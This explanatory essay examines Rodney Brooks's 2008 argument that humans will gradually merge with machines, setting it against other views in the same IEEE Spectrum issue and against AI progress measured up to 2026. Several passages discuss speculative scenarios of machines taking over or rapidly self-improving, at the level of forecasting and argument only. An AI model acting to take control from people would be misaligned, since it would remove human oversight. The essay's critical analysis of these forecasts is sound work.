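# Rodney Brooks's "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot": gradual merger instead of a singularity

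## What the essay argues and where it came from

"I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot" is an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks about the future of machine intelligence. IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published it in June 2008 (volume 45, issue 6, pages 68 to 71) in a special report on the singularity, a predicted point at which machines or enhanced minds surpass human intelligence and change the world in ways we can't foresee. Brooks expected machines to match people eventually, but over a long period in which people would change too. According to the abstract, powerful artificial intelligence is "already evolving symbiotically with us" rather than springing from a sudden "big bang".

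Brooks was then a professor of robotics at MIT, where he had directed the main artificial intelligence laboratory until 2007. He also co-founded the robot maker iRobot and was its chief technology officer until 2008, according to his official biography, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*. iRobot made the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a room. In the late 1980s, Brooks had helped change robotics by arguing against top-down programming, which works only when the programmer controls everything around the robot, according to Baker's *Not Quite HAL 9000, but It Vacuums* (2008). His alternative, inspired by animals, produced Genghis, a robot that walked over rough ground by following simple rules, and later the humanoids Cog and Kismet. In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?* (2000), Brooks acknowledged that the robots of the day could not tell a vacuum cleaner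 from an ironing board.

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with the broad mental abilities of a person, rather than skill at a particular task such as chess. A standalone superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people that is not part of any human body or brain. In the usual story of the singularity, an AGI soon leads to a standalone superintelligence. *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008), a post on the blog Thinking as a Hobby, quotes Glenn Zorpette, who introduced the Spectrum issue, describing machines that design smarter machines, with a new generation every few weeks or days. Brooks wrote his essay to explain why he doubted this story.

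### The argument, step by step

IEEE keeps the original essay behind a paywall. The fullest open text is Andy Ross's abridgement of the whole 2008 IEEE Spectrum issue, *The Singularity*. Ross dropped sentences without marking the cuts, so what follows paraphrases the abridgement rather than quoting it.

Brooks starts from the claim that people are machines, made of billions upon billions of biomolecules that interact according to rules from physics and chemistry. He argues that if scientists learn the rules that govern brains, engineers could in principle reproduce them in another material, such as silicon and steel. Brooks believes the result would have real human-level intelligence, real emotions and even consciousness. He is not sceptical about AGI, and in a talk the year before, partly transcribed by goatchurch (2007) in *The Panasonic Professor*, he pointed out that he had said "when",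 not "if".

Brooks disagrees with some researchers about how the singularity will happen. They expect an AGI to improve itself in a feedback loop until its understanding far exceeds ours, leading either to a kind of paradise or to war with the machines. Brooks grants that these arguments are plausible but says that doesn't make them certain. He expects today's mildly intelligent systems to improve generation by generation, under the usual economic and social pressures, so that the singularity will be a period rather than an event. He strongly suspects that machines with thought and consciousness recognizably like ours will not arrive before 2030.

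Meanwhile, people will alter themselves with advanced sensory devices and prosthetics, and robots will acquire parts made of artificial but organic materials. Some parts may end up fitting both. This two-way change is what "merger" means here. Brooks therefore argues that machines will not take over from us, because there will be no "us" to take over from, at least in the present, purely biological sense. He thinks the merger will probably come before a standalone superintelligence. He also argues that people need not fear their machines, because they will stay a step ahead by putting the same technologies into their own heads and bodies.

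Brooks hedges a good deal. Faster computers have made many problems easier, but he thinks AGI also needs fundamental breakthroughs. He allows that some essential part of intelligence may not lend itself to computation, in which case researchers would need a new conceptual framework. He writes that building a machine with four abilities that young children have may take 10 years or 100. The low end of that range is 2018, well before 2030, which he treats as the earliest likely date for AGI. The two estimates are compatible only if these abilities are necessary for AGI but not sufficient, which is roughly how he presents them.

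Brooks also raises the possibility that some kind of AGI already exists, unnoticed, on Google's servers, which he thought were probably the biggest computer network on the planet. At the Singularity Summit in September 2007, he asked Peter Norvig, Google's head of research, whether the company had seen any unexpected emergent properties in its network. Brooks reports that Norvig said it had not.

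Accounts from the time are less clear-cut. Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*, quoted Norvig as saying that Google's staff had all been surprised, because they had thought their index simply reflected the Web. Website optimizers reacted to each move Google made, Google reacted to them, and the Web shifted as a result. Norvig also mentioned odd behaviour between switches balancing bandwidth. A blog post, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), names Brooks as the questioner and gives the same main answer. None of this amounts to a mind, so Brooks's point still holds, but Norvig had told him about real surprises. The test was also weak, because asking engineers what they have noticed cannot rule out an intelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody has noticed.

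### Three claims in one

The essay runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Progress is gradual: machine intelligence grows over a period, without a sudden jump.
2. Merger comes first: people take machine parts into their bodies before anyone builds a standalone superintelligence.
3. Merger keeps people safe: altered people stay ahead of pure machines, which therefore cannot take over.

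Gradual progress in machine ability does not show that merger comes first, because the order also depends on how quickly people adopt implants. Chess is a counterexample, which Brooks describes in *Flesh and Machines* (2002), his book about robots and people. Richard Greenblatt's program beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1967, and thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to Brooks, Deep Blue was not very different from the program of the 1960s, except that it searched much faster, at 200 million positions a second. Chess machines went gradually from amateur level to superhuman without the human players merging with machines.

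Brooks has evidence that people are moving towards merger, since they already wear and implant machine parts. But the abridged essay doesn't compare how fast people are changing with how fast machines are advancing. His range of 10 to 100 years makes this omission more serious, because people would have plenty of time to change in a century but very little in a decade.

Merger would not make people safe even if it came first. The remark that there will be no "us" is partly a point about words. If everyone alive in 2060 had implants, a more capable machine could still damage their lives and interests, and calling them hybrids would not protect them. The idea that people will stay a step ahead is more substantial, but it assumes that a person plus a technology always beats the technology alone. That is reasonable while the machine is worse than the person at many things, but much less obvious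 once the machine is better at nearly everything and the brain is the slow part of the combination. It also matters which implants people adopt, since one that restores hearing does not help its wearer outthink a computer.

In a 2002 interview for Salon's *Flesh, robots and God*, Brooks described a route to safety that does not require merger. He said that people would build robots incrementally over 20 to 40 years, decide which traits they liked, and put in controls where they did not like what they saw. In this argument, gradual progress supports safety directly, provided that people notice problems in time and agree on what to do about them. Ross's version of the 2008 essay does not contain this argument, and its closing reassurance depends on merger.

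### Earlier versions, 2000 to 2007

Brooks had already made the merger argument in 2000, eight years before the essay, when the website Edge asked its contributors for the most important unreported story of the day. In his answer, *People are Morphing into Machines* (Brooks, 2000), he wrote that reporters kept asking him whether smart robots would decide that people were useless and take over. He had recently realized that this would never happen, because there would be no people for pure robots to take over from. He ended by saying that the "robot-people" would be a step ahead of the robots.

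Brooks pointed to changes already under way. Thousands of deaf people could hear through cochlear implants, which connect electronics directly to nerves. Trials of retina chips for some kinds of blindness had started. A colleague who had lost both legs stepped out of a laboratory elevator on prototype robot legs with exposed wiring. Brooks also cited laser eye surgery and gene therapy, and forecast internet implants that students would have to switch off during exams. He expected the first decades of the century to be a "moral battleground" in which some cultures accepted such changes sooner than others. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, since a society that refused the technology would still contain an unaltered "us".

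In his 2000 answer, Brooks did not discuss how fast machine intelligence would grow. He had already made the merger and safety claims, but only later added gradualism and put it first. He also softened his forecast from saying in 2000 that a takeover would "never" happen to saying in 2008 that it was less likely than a merger.

*Flesh and Machines* extended the idea of merger from implants to biology. In a passage from page 236, reproduced on the Stanford page *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, Brooks predicts that people will redesign their own bodies and genomes the way they now redesign machines. Mere robots will not take over from us, he writes, because "We will be taking over from ourselves". The reassurance is odd, since humanity as it now exists is still replaced, though by its own descendants and by choice.

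Brooks already held a gradualist view by then. In the 2002 interview with Salon, he said that people would build robots one after another and would not build any that could suddenly take over the world. He titled his talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit "The Singularity: A Period, Not an Event". Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, reported that Brooks drew a comparison with the Parisians who watched the first hot air balloons in the 18th century and had no basis for worrying about aircraft noise or crowded skies. He argued that films about the future are mistaken to add just one new thing to the present world, because by the time an AGI appears, many people will have neural implants and the world will differ in other ways too. He thought an AGI was about as likely to emerge by accident as someone was to accidentally build a 747 in the back yard. But he also raised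 the possibilities that an AI might regard humans the way humans regard chipmunks, and that people are not clever enough to build an AGI. Norvig, speaking the next day, also called the singularity a period and not a point.

### The machine premise and Talbott's objection

The essay covers the claim that people are machines in only a few lines. Brooks develops it in *Flesh and Machines*, where he describes a machine as a collection of components that interact by rules, with nothing in it beyond what mathematics, physics and chemistry can explain. He admits he chose the word "machine" partly to "brutalize the reader a little".

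Steve Talbott, who edited the newsletter NetFuture, thought it did nothing but brutalize. In a review also headed *Flesh and Machines*, Talbott (2003) complained that Brooks states the premise half a dozen times in three pages and never argues for it. Talbott wrote that if explanation runs from the bottom up, Brooks has to start at the bottom, where physicists find quantum effects that look nothing like a machine. If Brooks would rather start higher up, with biomolecules, he needs a reason for choosing that level over the living organism or consciousness. Talbott added that the old puzzles of biology, such as how an organism keeps its order and form, recur at the molecular level, for example in how proteins fold.

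Brooks's main positive argument in the book is a thought experiment. He starts with a copy of a person, made of identical matter, which would have emotions and surely be conscious. Changing the copy a little should do no harm, since every newborn differs from all earlier people and still grows up to think and feel. Repeated small changes may eventually produce something made of silicon and steel that works as a person does.

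This argument does not answer Talbott, because it assumes that people are machines. It also has a gap, since many small changes that each seem harmless can add up to a large, harmful one. The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate what neurons do. His best-known example is a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands none of it. Brooks replies that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either, so the whole system might understand even though the man does not. He concedes that something beyond a set of rules might be necessary.

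Brooks spends much of the rest of his case attacking the alternatives. A critic who denies that people are machines, but also rejects souls and life forces, has to propose some new ingredient. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed quantum effects in tiny tubes inside cells, and the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a new basic property of the universe, comparable to the spin of a particle. Brooks objects that neither had any data, though he allows that either could be right. He also suggests that his opponents fear losing their special place in nature. Talbott replied with a diagnosis of reductionists borrowed from Carl Jung, but neither psychological claim is evidence about whether people are machines.

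Talbott is right on the narrow point, and Brooks more or less says so. Brooks writes that the arguments come down to "core sets of unshakable beliefs", and he presents the machine premise as one of his. Talbott's appeal to quantum physics is weaker, because Brooks asks only that the parts follow physical rules, and quantum mechanics consists of such rules. Brooks had already allowed for some "funny randomness" from quantum mechanics in his 2000 article on robot rights.

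The essay's forecasts hardly depend on the premise. Cochlear implants work whatever consciousness turns out to be, and a machine could outperform people without feeling anything. The premise matters much more to whether people will one day owe robots moral concern, a question that takes up a good part of the book.

### The missing ingredient

Brooks distinguishes being a machine from being a computer. In 2000 he wrote that large enough computers could model all the molecular interactions in a person, but added "(we think)". A few months later he was less sure. In *The relationship between matter and life*, published in *Nature*, Brooks (2001) asked why robots and simulated organisms never seem as alive as real ones. He suggested that researchers might have a few parameters wrong, their models might be too simple, their computers might be too slow, or they might be missing something fundamental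 that nobody had yet imagined.

In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks bets that we are missing an idea, which he calls "the juice". He guesses that it is a piece of mathematics, not a life force or even new physics, and explains it by analogy. Programmers who simulate falling objects but leave out mass are encouraged at first, because everything falls at the same rate and the simulation looks right. But when they try to simulate collisions, no amount of extra computing power or adjustment makes them work. Brooks acknowledges that he has no data for the juice, and that he had criticized Penrose and Chalmers for the same thing.

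Brooks suspected that the main problem was thinking of the brain as a computer. In *Beyond Computation*, Brooks (2002) remarked that "maybe there's more to us than computation". People had compared the brain to a steam engine, then to a telephone exchange, then to a digital computer, always picking the best technology of the day. He returned to this in the year of the Spectrum essay, when Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. In *Computation as the Ultimate Metaphor*, Brooks (2008) wrote that a scientist can describe Pluto as computing its own orbit, but Newton's mechanics is much simpler, and he suspected that better and less computational descriptions of thinking would turn up too. He still had no doubt that some mechanism explains thought, and he still used computation to build robots. He questioned computation again in a later talk, *The Cul-de-Sac of the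 Computational Metaphor*, while calling himself a "materialist reductionist", and his *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles* lists a column from 2021 or 2022 on whether computation is the right way to think about cognition.

This doubt supports his caution about dates but weakens his case for gradual progress. Brooks wrote in Nature that a single new mathematical idea might enable rapid progress across artificial intelligence. In another analogy, he imagines scientists from a society without computers trying to understand a working one. They make little progress until they invent the notion of computation, then advance quickly and eventually build their own. A field in that position could advance slowly for decades and then very fast, which is closer to the sudden arrival he argues against than to steady improvement over generations. In the book, however, he suggests that perception, learning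 and consciousness may each require a different missing idea. If researchers found those ideas one at a time, many years apart, progress could still be gradual overall.

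## The other views in the 2008 issue

Glenn Zorpette, IEEE Spectrum's executive editor, opened the special report with *Waiting for the Rapture*, an editorial attacking people who hope that the singularity will save them from death. They expect to survive by uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer so that it outlives the body. Zorpette singles out the inventor Ray Kurzweil and notes that the promised breakthroughs conveniently fall within the lifetimes of the people promising them. That timing is a reason for suspicion, but neither it nor the remark that "we all know it's wrong" shows that these people are wrong.

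Zorpette was more sympathetic to the rest of the idea. He thinks a conscious machine will eventually be built, though perhaps not for centuries, and he expects electronics to "enhance and fuse with biology" in the coming years, which is close to Brooks's merger. For the articles, he mostly chose people who had not publicly embraced or rejected the singularity.

One blogger, in *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008), wrote that the contributors had aimed their scorn at immortality, uploading and runaway AI, which the blogger considered distractions from the real issues. The technology writer Nicholas Carr, in *What we talk about when we talk about singularity*, found enthusiasm and scepticism "sometimes in the same article".

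The magazine also printed a two-page chart by Paul Wallich, *Who's Who in the Singularity* (2008), which sorted well-known figures by their beliefs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that it marked him in green as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years. It also correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. The two are just about compatible, since the 30 years ran to 2038, but "true believer" is a strange label for someone who gave that estimate. Bostrom also disowned the "central argument" attributed to him, that people would one day kick themselves for not having brought the singularity about sooner. He was replying to a critic who had called the issue a "sad little attempt at Singularity coverage" and the chart its one bright spot.

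### Vinge and the hard takeoff

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, started the modern singularity movement with a 1993 essay, in which he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. He stood by that forecast, barring catastrophe, in his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, and repeated it in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). Vinge treats 2030 as roughly the latest likely year, while Brooks treats it as the earliest.

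Vinge lists five routes, which he expects to combine:

- AI: researchers create superhuman intelligence in computers.
- Intelligence amplification: people become more intelligent by coupling themselves to computers, whether through screens or implants.
- Biomedical: people improve the workings of their own brains directly.
- Internet: humanity, with its networks and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
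- Digital Gaia: the same happens to the network of small processors embedded in everyday objects.

Brooks offers merger as a reason not to expect machines to take over. Vinge saw coupling people to computers as one of the ways a singularity could happen, and he thought it was near. He wrote that a trained person with the right computer could already look very smart, and that a head-up display with search and modelling tools would add a kind of artificial intuition. In *time will tell*, an interview in 3:AM Magazine, he said that both amplifying people this way and the Internet route were attractive because people had a lot of potential for moral improvement.

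Vinge disagrees with Brooks most sharply about speed. In notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he describes a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, perhaps with no agreed beginning or end, and gives Kurzweil's work as an example. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human to far superhuman machine intelligence within hours, days or weeks. By these definitions, Brooks's "period, not an event" is a soft takeoff, like Kurzweil's.

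Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes Vinge's case for a hard takeoff. He imagines researchers trying variations on a general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". He thinks this is possible because malicious software can spread extremely fast, as the Slammer worm did in 2003, and because the last event of this size was the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

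The Slammer worm shows how quickly a finished program could spread to other computers, so a single success could matter a great deal. But the worm only copied itself onto machines that already shared a flaw, and it did not become more intelligent as it spread. The rise of humans, which took far longer than hours, supports the idea that superhuman machines would eventually change the world much faster than we do, but it gives little evidence of how quickly anyone could get from a human-level machine to a superhuman one.

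Vinge also responds directly to Brooks's suggestion that computation may be the wrong way to think about the brain. He grants that this could stop everything if researchers are badly wrong about the nature of thought, but replies that the relevant research goes well beyond formal computation. This is a good answer for the routes that start with a working human brain, but a weaker one for pure AI, which has to run on computers. For pure AI, Vinge prefers to look at tasks. He borrows an image from the economist Robin Hanson, describing the tasks that only people can do as a former continent that rising water has reduced to islands, and asks whether any island is safe.

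Vinge also replies to Brooks's suggestion that an AGI might already exist unnoticed. He thinks the Internet route would leave the most room for argument about whether a singularity had happened, because there might be no obvious superhuman actor. Digital Gaia would be harder to miss, since everyday objects would start behaving strangely.

### Kurzweil, Nordmann and the trend lines

Kurzweil also forecasts a merger, so he and Brooks disagree mainly about how soon it will come and what will drive it. Kurzweil argues that as computing power grows exponentially, researchers use it to learn how biology works and build better technology from what they learn, which people then use to overcome their own biological limits. In his essay, Brooks reports that Kurzweil and his colleagues expected a superhuman AGI within two or three decades.

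Brooks and Kurzweil had already argued about software. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks agreed that computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades but objected that Kurzweil had no prescription for the software of intelligence. Kurzweil (2002) replied in *Review of Flesh and Machines* that the software would come from reverse engineering the brain, a source he thought Brooks had hardly discussed. Brooks had also objected that Kurzweil ignored the influence of the body and of the hormones and other chemicals that bathe the brain. Kurzweil answered that the chemicals carry little information and are easier to model than neurons. He added that a roboticist should know that engineers can give a machine a body, and that a virtual body might do as well.

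Kurzweil believed that researchers already had parts of "the juice", Brooks's missing idea, such as self-organization and massive parallelism. He expected the rest to come from studying the brain. That is a direction for research, but it doesn't establish what researchers will find or when, and Brooks had no software to offer either.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) criticizes the trend lines used to predict a singularity. Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Even they expected it to run into physical limits. Nordmann objects to extending the curve indefinitely, and even more to applying it to biology and the study of the mind, where nobody has shown that it holds.

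One of his examples, the brain-computer interface, bears directly on merger. This device connects the brain to a machine by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. According to Nordmann, people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. But almost any curve can be drawn through two points. If the rate rose by the same amount each year, it would reach about 170 bits a minute in 2020, and if it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, about 1.4 million. Nordmann adds that the forecast ignores the intense concentration users needed to send each bit, which made the method much more tedious than talking.

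Nordmann is less convincing when he claims that progress has not sped up at all. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and the computer, while child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Commenters on the article pointed out that the result depends on which inventions he counts. One added that past acceleration is only supporting evidence, and that the real question is whether anyone can build a self-improving AI. Vinge largely conceded the point about trends, writing that anyone who uses them for outright forecasts is asking for embarrassment. Brooks relies on trends less than Kurzweil does, but he too extrapolates from the implants of his day to a future in which everyone has them.

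### Hanson's copied workers

Hanson reaches an extreme forecast without assuming that machines would become much smarter than people. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into three periods of steady growth. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 900, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Each change of period sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250. Another jump of that size, he writes, would make the economy double every week to a month. His figures give a slightly slower result, a doubling time of about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

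Two earlier jumps are thin evidence for a third, as Hanson partly admits, but he also explains what could cause one. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour could speed up the whole economy so much. His candidate is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, model how each type of neuron part turns input into output, and run the result on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost a few thousand. Employers could then produce trained workers faster than parents can raise children, and more cheaply every year as computers improved.

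Hanson guesses that this is the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century, because nobody would have to understand the mind first. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) give a good reason to doubt that. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but more than two decades later nobody had a working model of its nervous system. The same example counts against Kurzweil's hope of getting software from the brain.

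If Hanson is right, merging with machines does not keep people ahead, because an emulation is a separate worker rather than part of someone's body. Employers could copy the best emulation as often as they liked and run it faster than any biological brain, with or without an implant. People would also have little time to adapt. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs. Brooks might reply that emulations are still people of a kind, but that would do little to help anyone who had not been copied.

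Hanson doesn't expect a war with robots. He argues that wars happen mostly between separate groups, and that robots that trade and work with people would have little reason to exterminate them. Most people could no longer live on their wages, but a small share of the new wealth would keep them comfortable. Only people who own something would benefit, and only while the machines respect their property.

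The published version also makes Hanson sound surer than he was. According to his blog, he wrote in his last draft that the coming change "may" be "just as dramatic" as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but in the printed version he expects it to be more dramatic.

Hanson was sceptical of Vinge's kind of takeoff, in which a single project races ahead of everyone else. Later in 2008, he debated a similar idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took it more seriously. Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that planned to improve its tools until it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains.

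### Horgan and the problem of wiring up a brain

In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science journalist Horgan (2008) reports that brain specialists find most of this naive. The neuroscientist Eric Kandel told him that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. Believers in the singularity often estimate the brain's power by multiplying a quadrillion synapses, the connections between neurons, by 10 signals a second. That gives 10 quadrillion operations a second, which Horgan agreed supercomputers would probably exceed within a decade. But the estimate is right only if those signals are all the computing a brain does. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that genes and hormones compute as well, in which case the true figure could be many orders of magnitude higher. Kurzweil had treated the same chemicals as a minor complication.

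Researchers also didn't know the neural code, the rules by which patterns of signals stand for things. Information might lie in how often a neuron fires, in the exact timing between signals, or in many neurons firing together. Christof Koch, a source for Horgan and also a contributor to the issue, thought there might be no universal rule.

Horgan uses this mainly to argue against uploading, but it is also relevant to Brooks's merger. Precisely recording from neurons or stimulating them required electrodes, which surgeons had to insert through holes drilled in the skull, at the risk of infection and brain damage. Healthy people have little reason to accept those risks for a modest benefit.

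This weakens Brooks's case more for some implants than for others. Horgan also describes monkeys that learned to control robotic arms through chips in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, even though no one knew how memories are encoded. Because an animal can adapt to a crude connection, Brooks's forecast of better prosthetics still stands, but implants that improve thinking may well require the understanding that neuroscientists lacked.

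### Koch and Tononi on minds without bodies

Brooks concluded from his robotic insects that an AI system needs to be coupled to a body, and he expected future AGIs to take the form of robots. Koch and Tononi argue that a conscious machine would need neither senses nor movement. Dreamers have vivid experiences even though they are largely cut off from the world and can barely move. After a stroke left him almost completely paralysed, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eye. Koch and Tononi use similar cases to also rule out emotion, memory, attention, self-reflection and language as requirements.

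In their view, the key property is integrated information, which they call Φ and measure in bits. Roughly, Φ is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate independently. A light sensor with two possible states, light and dark, generates 1 bit. A simple camera with a million such sensors has 2 to the power of a million possible states, so it generates a million bits. But the camera's Φ is zero, because each sensor works independently and together they account for all million bits.

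This conflicts with Brooks less than it seems to, because he was talking mainly about how to get intelligence, while Koch and Tononi were talking about what experience requires once a mind exists. They leave open whether a child needs contact with the world to become conscious. The sharper conflict is over design. Φ is low in systems made of nearly independent modules, and Brooks had built his walking robot Genghis from a few dozen simple programs running in parallel. Genghis would probably have a low Φ, however lifelike it looked.

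Koch and Tononi also proposed testing whether a machine is conscious by asking it to explain what is happening in a picture, such as a film still of a liquor store robbery. To pass, it would have to do this as well as a person could, for any scene. No program came close in 2008. AI models now routinely describe such pictures, but under Koch and Tononi's theory that can't settle whether they are conscious, because Φ depends on how a system works inside, not on what it can describe.

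### Where the authors really part

After reading the whole issue, Hanson was sad that opponents so rarely addressed one another's arguments. He thought only Vinge had responded directly to the others. The contributors were often arguing about different things. Zorpette and Horgan attacked promises of immortality that Brooks had not made, and Hanson's forecast of growth did not depend on whether his emulated workers felt anything.

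The contributors disagree about how fast machines will improve. Vinge allows for a change within hours, Hanson for an economic upheaval within a few years, and Brooks for generations of gradually better machines. The best argument for Brooks's side came from the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, in short comments elsewhere in the issue. Hawkins argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, not just on brain size or algorithms, and that exponential growth always runs out of resources. He still thought machines might surpass people quickly, but without runaway improvement.

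The contributors also disagree about whether merger or a standalone superintelligence will come first. Brooks and Kurzweil expect merger. Hanson expects separate machine workers, and John Casti, who builds computer models of human societies, predicts that people and machines will go their separate ways. Vinge leaves the order open. Horgan's evidence matters most here, because the difficulty of connecting electronics to the brain slows merger without necessarily slowing AI, which programmers can improve without brain surgery.

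## Has machine intelligence arrived gradually?

Brooks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that any true AGI would need the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. He thought that building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100. Eighteen years later nobody has built one, but machines have progressed much further in some of these abilities than in others.

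### The four child-level abilities

Language is the clearest success. Today's AI models answer questions about long documents, follow complicated instructions and translate between dozens of languages, which no 4-year-old can do. They learn from far more words than any child hears, but Brooks's standard was about what a machine can do, not how it learns.

Object recognition is harder to score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The Google researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants, each built from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

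The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

These scores don't translate directly into a child's age. A 2-year-old could not answer either example, because one requires counting and the other reading. The selection of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary pictures. But toddlers can recognize a toy from an odd angle, half hidden under a sofa, which questions about still images barely test. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks on visual skills that people develop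 in their first months. In one task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which newer models have since replaced, picked the wrong piece to fill a gap in a honeycomb. Machines have met Brooks's standard if it means naming the things in a picture, but probably not if it means seeing as dependably as a small child.

Dexterity is the furthest behind. A 6-year-old can do up buttons, use scissors and fish a coin out of a pocket without looking. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots and described it as an advance in dexterity and reliability. That is progress over earlier robots, which were much less dexterous than a child.

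Brooks has become one of the main critics of humanoid robotics. In 2008 he saw no reason why the world should not have humanoid robots with agile legs and dexterous hands by the middle of the century. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) argues that the most popular way of teaching them to use their hands, training on videos of people at work, will fail because videos don't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and engineers have no comparable way of collecting touch data, let alone decades of it. Brooks also warns that full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand near, because they need a lot of energy to stay upright and release it when they fall. These criticisms don't contradict his 2008 view, since they concern current robots and methods and 2050 is still a long way off.

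Psychologists measure social understanding with tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want or feel. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared AI models with 1,907 people. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at spotting indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. It did badly at recognizing a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realizing it. Children usually learn to do this between about 7 and 11, close to the age Brooks chose. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker knew but tended not to give a definite answer.

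Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4. But all these tests use short written stories, in which the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. An 8-year-old in a playground has to notice who is upset, who is pretending and who has just been left out, while taking part in the game. Brooks probably had in mind a robot living among people. Passing the written tests is good evidence of social reasoning, but weak evidence that a machine could do that.

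### Famous theorems and coffee mugs

Meanwhile, AI has made breakthroughs in mathematics, a field Brooks did not put on his list. Kelly and colleagues open their paper by noting that models capable of such advances can still fail at tasks most people find trivial. They cite formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also cite a reported formalization in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. In programming, AI has reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university students.

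Roboticists had long known that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse. Hans Moravec made the point in the 1980s, and Brooks built his career on it. But Brooks's list of four abilities suggests that a machine must first match the abilities of children, and it does not obviously allow for a machine that can advance mathematics but lacks the dexterity of a 6-year-old. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, came closer to describing such a machine in a comment in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum. He was sceptical about the singularity, and he doubted that machines would match human fingers and bodies even if they became "intellectually more capable than humans".

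A machine doesn't need all four abilities to have large effects. If researchers can automate much of science and software with a system that has no hands, the world may change a great deal before any machine passes Brooks's test for AGI.

### Steady growth can be very fast

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to do each task in a set made up mostly of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

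Progress with a constant doubling time is gradual in that no single model has to make a sudden leap. But doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. If the trend continued from 27 hours, models could, by the autumn of 2028, do tasks that take a person about 2,000 hours, or a full working year. Brooks contrasted gradual progress with a "big bang", and growth this smooth and steep fits neither description well. His optimism depends on people having time to adapt, and progress can be smooth but still too fast for that.

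Forecasters have found the pace hard to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her software forecasts much too conservative. A new model had reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after its predecessor reached about five. Her original guess turned out to be close to METR's November figure, though METR had changed the tasks by then. The estimates are also noisy. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

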